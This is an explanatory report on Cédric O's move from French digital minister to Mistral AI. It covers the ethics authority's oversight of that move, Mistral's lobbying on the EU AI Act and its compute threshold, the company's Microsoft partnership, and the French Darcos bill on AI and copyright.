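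Each of these approvals concerns only the job described in the request, and neither opinion mentions Mistral or the file. They therefore don't show that the HATVP had found nothing wrong over Mistral. The HATVP did write both times that the move raised no doubt about O's duty to prevent conflicts of interest, but it meant his duty while he was a minister. It had used the same wording about Artefact in 2023. The opinions do show that the controversy over Mistral did not lead the HATVP to block his other work.

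The Solocal opinion also shows how much the system relies on trust. The HATVP ruled out the criminal risk based on O's own statement that he had taken no relevant decision about the company. It could do little else in a few weeks without evidence to the contrary, but relying on his word makes later checks more important.

In February 2026, when parliament was considering whether to reappoint Jean Maïa, the HATVP's president, Philippe Latombe questioned him about this. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 37* (2026), Latombe said that some of the authority's decisions could seem too permissive. He cited a former digital minister who had become a shareholder and adviser of a well-known French AI company and lobbied the EU institutions for it. Latombe did not name O, but the description fits nobody else.

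Maïa replied that the case raised the question of whether the HATVP could enforce its own reservations. A recently adopted inspection plan was meant to help it do so, and a new unit would search public sources for information on how people complied. He did not mention the file or say whether O had complied. He also told the committee that the six additional posts he had requested for 2026 would not be created.

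Enforcement matters because the HATVP seldom refuses a move outright. In 2025, it approved a move with reservations in 76.7% of its opinions and found the move incompatible in 3% (HATVP, 2026). If nobody checks whether a reservation is followed, compliance depends on the person concerned. In a longer review of its work, the HATVP (2026) acknowledged that it could follow up reservations more effectively.

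Agnès Roblot-Troizier, a law professor nominated to the HATVP's board, defended the general approach at the same session. She declined to judge the case Latombe had raised because she had not seen the file. She thought the authority had to prevent conflicts of interest without discouraging people from taking public office, especially where expertise is rare. This is a good argument against banning former digital ministers from the technology industry, but a weaker one against a temporary ban on lobbying, which would leave them free to do other work there.

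O testified under oath before Latombe's committee of inquiry in May 2026. The Assemblée nationale record of the hearing, which lasted just over an hour, contains no questions about the HATVP, its reservations or the file.

### Whether O changed his position

The inquiry's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, asked about another common criticism, that O had favoured regulation as a minister and opposed it once he had a stake in Mistral. She said she understood that his position had shifted as the AI Act developed, and remarked that people speak differently for a company than for the state. O answered that his positions had not changed "d'un iota" (by one iota) and offered to send her quotations to prove it. He said he had always considered Europe's attitude to innovation "an enormous problem".

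The critics' main evidence is O's call for "more regulation" in New York in 2022. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes only two sentences of it, without the question he was answering. Neither sentence concerns duties for AI models as such, which he fought in 2023.

The French compromise text of May 2022 is a better test of O's consistency, because it set out actual rules for general-purpose AI while he was the minister responsible. But unlike Article 28b, it exempted small companies and developers that ruled out high-risk uses. O could therefore have supported the text and opposed Article 28b without contradicting himself.

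"Not by one iota" still seems too strong. O went from publicly asking for more regulation to leading a campaign against part of a regulation, so at least his emphasis had changed. A complete reversal is unproven. In 2026 he supported strict rules on AI products for children, which is the business he had newly entered, and this counts against the idea that he simply follows his financial interests.

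Even if O's views have been consistent, that would not remove the conflict of interest. A former minister can sincerely hold the same view for ten years and still give one company an unfair advantage by promoting that view through contacts he made in office.

### Whether Mistral acted as a front for Microsoft

In February 2024, less than three months after the deal on the AI Act, Mistral and Microsoft announced a partnership in which Microsoft would invest €15 million and Mistral would train and distribute models on Microsoft's servers. This was awkward for the governments that had defended Mistral as a way to reduce Europe's dependence on American technology. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi asked whether the companies were already preparing the partnership during the AI Act negotiations.

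Green members of the European Parliament asked Breton and Margrethe Vestager, the competition commissioner, to examine whether Microsoft had used Mistral as a front for its lobbying, in breach of the rules on transparency and conflicts of interest. The Commission separately announced that it would look into the partnership under competition law. Such a review concerns the deal's effect on the market, so it would not settle who had lobbied for whom. Corporate Europe Observatory's account includes no reply from Mistral to the accusation.

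Some evidence on the timing came that June. Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said the talks over the investment had taken "some months of work". Bertuzzi concluded that Mistral had been negotiating with Microsoft while it lobbied to soften the Act. Smith's phrase is vague, but the conclusion is plausible. If the talks began three months before the announcement, they started in November 2023, the month of the non-paper; if they began two months before, they started in December, when negotiators reached their deal.

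Mistral had its own reasons to oppose the rules, so its overlap with Microsoft doesn't make it a front for the company. O was campaigning against the rules by June 2023, within about three months of Mistral's founding. By October, Microsoft had accepted rules for the most capable models, while Mistral still argued against regulating models at all. Microsoft's investment was also small, about a seventh of what Mistral had raised in its first round, although access to Microsoft's servers and customers was probably worth more to Mistral than the cash.

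The stronger complaint is about disclosure. Ministers were risking the collapse of the AI Act partly to protect Mistral as a European alternative to the American companies. If Mistral was already in talks with Microsoft, the ministers and the members of the European Parliament they were negotiating with had good reason to want to know.

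## Mistral's public affairs team and Mensch's positions, 2024 to 2026

O stopped advising Mistral on public affairs in February 2024. Audrey Herblin-Stoop, an employee who had run public affairs for Twitter in France, took over the work. She described the job to Paris city councillors on 3 April 2024, according to Ville de Paris' *Auditions d'acteurs du secteur de l'intelligence artificielle (IA)* (2024). Mistral then had about 43 employees, and councillor Emmanuel Coblence asked why a start-up full of researchers needed a director of public affairs.

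She answered that governments were regulating AI earlier than previous technologies to avoid repeating their mistakes with social networks, so Mistral's growth depended on understanding the rules. She added that companies too often hired someone for this only once they had a problem. She also handled communications.

She said Mistral was not against regulation and called such opposition "sterile". She worried about regulatory capture. Large companies can easily comply with complicated rules, so they have a reason to let the rules grow complicated and shut out smaller rivals. Google, Meta and OpenAI had many people doing her job, while she was "all alone for the whole world". The imbalance was real, but Mistral had managed well without a large lobbying staff. Only months earlier, three governments had nearly brought down the AI Act over a position Mistral shared.

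By May 2026 Mistral had about 1,000 employees, and Herblin-Stoop was director of communications and public affairs.

### Living with the Act, 2024 and 2025

In early 2024 Mensch called the finished Act "perfectly manageable". Less than a year earlier, O had warned that the Parliament's version would in practice prohibit European language models. The final text placed much lighter requirements on ordinary models, so both men could have been sincere.

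Mensch still objected to disclosing training data, which he regarded as a trade secret. Developers build their models in broadly similar ways, so much of a company's advantage lies in how it selects and cleans its data. Herblin-Stoop told the councillors that open models allow regulators, researchers and associations to check how the technology works. But they cannot check training data that Mistral keeps secret, because a model's parameters do not reveal it.

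The Act requires only a public summary of the training data. Under the Commission's template of July 2025, developers must describe their main sources, including the web domains they scraped most heavily, but need not list individual works. This protects most of what Mensch wanted protected, and leaves an author unable to find out whether a particular book is in the data.

On 3 July 2025, Mensch joined dozens of other European chief executives in an open letter calling for a two-year pause in the Act, covering both the high-risk duties and those for GPAI models. The GPAI duties were due to start within a month. Yet when the Commission published the Code of Practice a week later, Mistral said it would sign. It accepted all three chapters (transparency, copyright, and safety and security). Meta refused to sign, and Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter.

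The two decisions are compatible. A company can want a law postponed and still want a known way to comply if the postponement fails, as it did for the model rules. Mistral also sells to banks, ministries and armed forces, which want suppliers that follow the law. But a company that could sign the whole Code within days probably did not urgently need two more years for its own models.

### The hearing of 12 May 2026

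Mensch and Herblin-Stoop testified under oath to the French parliamentary inquiry into digital dependence, a day before O did. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), Mensch complained that the EU's data protection law, its copyright rules and the AI Act set slightly different requirements for data on the internet. Each of the 27 member states also has its own enforcement body. He said the AI Act would come into force that August, although the duties for new GPAI models had already been in effect for nine months.

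Mistral's compliance team had five people, about one employee in 200. Mensch called compliance tiresome but feasible, much as he had in 2024. He worried that entrepreneurs would see all these rules and leave for the United States, but he gave no figures for how many do. He said the heaviest burden, ahead of the AI Act, was the lack of a single European market, which had forced him to set up companies in about ten countries and learn the tax, labour and stock-option rules of each.

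He also told the committee that "regulating to defend" European companies against American ones does not work. He argued that rules raise costs, which only large firms can absorb, and that the Americans have far more lobbyists in Brussels to shape how the rules apply.

But Mistral does want regulation in some areas. In 2024 Herblin-Stoop complained that three American groups controlled computing power, models, data and software. She wanted customers to be able to choose the AI model inside the software they buy, as they had once gained a choice of web browser. In February 2026 Mensch raised competition in cloud services with Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner. At the May hearing, he asked for faster building permits for data centres and a way to reserve electricity capacity, because he feared American companies would soon take up France's surplus power.

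His other priority was getting governments to direct more of their purchasing to European technology. He put public demand at almost half of Europe's GDP, but that is roughly the share of all public spending, including pensions and salaries. Public purchasing alone is usually estimated at around 14%. Herblin-Stoop supported a European preference in public contracts and a strict definition of a "sovereign" cloud. She said a registered office in Europe should not be enough to qualify, that no foreign entity should control the provider, and that the data should never fall under American jurisdiction.

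This is defensive regulation, even if Mensch describes it differently. It avoids his own objection, because lawyers can help a large American company meet a documentation duty but not avoid a ban on foreign control. It would also help Mistral directly, since Mensch estimated that public bodies provided about 20% of its software revenue, half of that from France. Broadly, he wants lighter duties on companies that develop models and firmer rules on cloud competition and public procurement.

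He applied the same reasoning to military customers, leaving responsibility for the use of a model with its user, as he did in 2023. Mistral advises the French armed forces on how reliable its tools are but claims no say over how they use them, because the army, unlike Mistral, answers to a democratic government.

### O's testimony on the Act

O, who testified the next day, no longer spoke for Mistral. He runs a French company of about thirty people that adapts other developers' models for education and sells its products directly to parents. The Assemblée nationale record shows that he regretted the postponement of the Act's high-risk duties, including those affecting children. The rules were not good for his business, he said, but it was normal for them to apply to anyone putting AI tools in children's hands. This put him at odds with Mensch, who had asked for those duties to be delayed.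 (The Act's education category is mostly about schools and training institutions, so it may not cover a product sold to parents.)

He continued to oppose the compute threshold. He argued that it made no sense to regulate a model for its power regardless of whether people used it to study clouds, develop medicines or recommend cat videos. He would accept strong obligations for risky uses, or for companies with so many users that others depended on them.

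His examples are weaker than they sound. The Act's model rules cover only general-purpose models, so they don't apply to a specialised weather model, however much computing power went into it. If a weather service uses a general-purpose model, the model's developer must comply with the rules. The Act also takes some account of reach, since the Commission can consider the number of business users when it decides whether a model below the threshold poses systemic risk.

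O said the threshold was no problem for Mistral, which had raised a lot of money, but was one for small companies. A rough calculation suggests that few of them come near it. If one chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10^25 FLOP takes

10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^10 seconds,

or about 7 million chip-hours. At €2 to €3 an hour, that costs €14 million to €21 million for the final training run alone, before salaries and failed experiments. O himself told the committee that a good European start-up could fairly easily raise €10 million to €30 million, so such a run could use up everything it had. He was right that powerful models will become cheaper to train. The Commission can raise the threshold in response, but a small company would have to trust it to do so in time.

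O also wrongly told the committee that a developer must seek authorisation once it crosses the threshold. Article 52 of the Act requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. It does not need permission to release the model, though the Commission can later require safety measures or order the company to restrict or withdraw it.

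He dated the model rules to September 2023, but that date fits only the extra tier for the most powerful models, and his own account suggests the rules began earlier. He said the Commission had "woken up" after a letter from Elon Musk about AI risks. In March 2023, Musk had signed the best-known such letter, which called for a pause in training the most powerful models.

### The rules that apply to Mistral now

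The digital omnibus postponed the high-risk duties (until December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education) but left the main duties for general-purpose models in place. Every general-purpose model that Mistral has released since 2 August 2025 must therefore meet the Act's basic duties, though those that qualify for the open-source exemption need no technical documentation. Its older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

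Mistral must also notify the Commission of any model above the compute threshold, open or not, and meet the additional duties for systemic risk. Mensch said Mistral would spend €1 billion on research and development in 2026, so it can afford training runs of that size.

The Commission has been able to enforce the model rules since August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Mistral reached the €1 billion in revenue that Mensch was aiming for by the end of the year, its maximum fine would be €30 million.

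### The charge against American rivals

At the May hearing, the committee's chair asked Mensch about Mythos, a model whose hacking ability had led the American company Anthropic to release it only to selected organisations. Mensch replied that an American competitor was very good at "marketing of fear". He said that such abilities had been rising predictably at every developer and that Mistral's models could find all the software flaws Mythos was credited with finding.

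Finding a flaw is easier once someone has announced it, so this does not prove that the models were equally capable. If many developers have models that can find such flaws, that is an argument for applying safety rules to more companies, including Mistral.

In June he went further, saying that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted regulation to stop competitors from catching up and that it would "solidify monopolies" (franceinfo, *Solidifier des monopoles*, 2026). Herblin-Stoop had made much the same argument in Paris two years earlier, when Mistral was a far smaller company.

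Mistral repeated the charge in September, as American calls to slow AI development grew. In a statement to the news agency AFP, it accused "some actors" of promoting rules designed to favour them over their competitors (Estado de Minas, *Empresa de IA Mistral critica atores que buscam 'fortalecer sua posição'*, 2026). On the day of the report, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind announced they were working on a body to oversee AI risks.

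In the statement, Mistral acknowledged that models become powerful once they have tools and some freedom to act, and said that careless use of AI agents had already had serious consequences. It proposed suitable computing infrastructure, proper oversight and strict separation of access rights. These are mostly precautions for the organisation that deploys a model, so Mistral was still placing most of the responsibility on deployers, as Mensch had in 2023. According to *Le grand coup de Mistral* (Rakt, 2026), Mensch spoke on CNBC later that month of negligence by some competitors and announced a model that he expected to narrow the gap with the Americans considerably.

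Market leaders sometimes support rules that hurt their rivals. Whether a rule does so depends on how legislators write it, and the reported statement was not about a specific rule. A licence that every developer must obtain would favour OpenAI and Anthropic, but the AI Act's threshold puts the heaviest duties on those who train the largest models, mostly American companies so far. Mistral also has a commercial interest in avoiding rules that would slow it down, because it is behind its rivals.

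### The Darcos bill on copyright

Mistral's main recent fight has been in France, over a bill by the senator Laure Darcos that the Senate passed unanimously in April 2026. Its single article, quoted in Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée à l'Assemblée* (2026), would shift part of the burden of proof in civil copyright cases to AI providers. If an author produced some indication that a provider had probably used their work, the court would presume that it had unless the provider proved otherwise. The indication could come from how the provider developed or deployed its AI system, or from the system's output, such as a long passage from a novel.

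The presumption would not make the use illegal. EU copyright law allows companies to copy works for data mining unless the rights holder has opted out, and a provider could still rely on that exception.

Mensch opposed the bill in a LinkedIn post in the name of technological sovereignty, industrial competitiveness and defence, and said he preferred a levy. This comes from *IA et droit d'auteur* (Le Fil IA, 2026), an AI-written summary of an article on the French news site Next. Afnum, a trade body for the digital industry, wanted the two sides to negotiate rather than go to court. The industry also warned that some models might leave France, but *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?* (Boero, 2026) notes that it gave no example.

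Creators reply that they cannot prove what is in a dataset they are not allowed to see. In May, 81 cultural organisations denounced "widespread looting" and said sacrificing intellectual property was not an act of sovereignty. *Mistral, c'est la France, la France, c'est Mistral* (2026), a Journal du Net opinion piece backed by the cultural sectors, called on France to support its AI companies while protecting authors, journalists and publishers.

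The creators have the better argument about evidence, because only the developer can search its own training data. But it may be hard for a developer to prove that it did not use a work. The text may have entered the dataset through quotations, pirated copies or translations on thousands of websites, and the developer might have to reveal part of that dataset to defend itself. A levy would avoid these disputes over proof and give creators some income without a lawsuit, but it would not tell them whether a company had used their work, or let them refuse. In a negotiation, a publisher that cannot credibly threaten to sue has little to bargain with.

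The National Assembly, the lower house, has never voted on the bill. It was on the agenda in June, but deputies from Ensemble, Macron's group, tabled about 110 amendments, according to Le Fil IA. Cécile Rap-Veber of Sacem, which collects royalties for songwriters and composers, called this obstruction. Time ran out, Burnod (2026) reported in the trade publication Satellifacts. Critics suspected Mistral of using its ties to Ensemble to prevent a debate, though some in the digital industry dispute this. The government was also unenthusiastic about the bill. It preferred negotiation to lawsuits and wanted a solution at European level.

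The Socialists then put the bill on the agenda for 19 November, when their group controlled the Assembly's business. Two days before the debate, at a conference in California, a moderator described Mistral as "sort of a personal project of Macron's". eNCA's *Mistral AI not French president's 'personal project'* (2026) quotes Mensch's reply: "We are not a personal project of Macron." Mensch said Macron had been very helpful, in the way that the American president promotes American technology. He expected support for Mistral to survive the April 2027 presidential election, in which the far-right candidate Marine Le Pen was leading the polls. The French state also holds an indirect stake in the company, which gives any future president a reason to want it to succeed.

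On 18 November the Assembly's culture committee adopted a compromise amendment (Burnod, 2026, *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos*). But Burnod (2026) reported in *PPL Darcos* that Le Pen's party, the National Rally, had joined Macron's group in trying to slow the bill with a series of further amendments. The deputies again ran out of time on 19 November. Mistral got the outcome it wanted, but its links with Macron's camp cannot fully explain that outcome if his main opponents were also delaying the bill.

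The bill is still pending, but it needs a new slot on the Assembly's agenda. Rights holders were already pressing Macron and his government to support twelve member states that planned to raise AI and copyright at EU level on 20 November, according to Burnod (2026) in *IA et droit d'auteur*.
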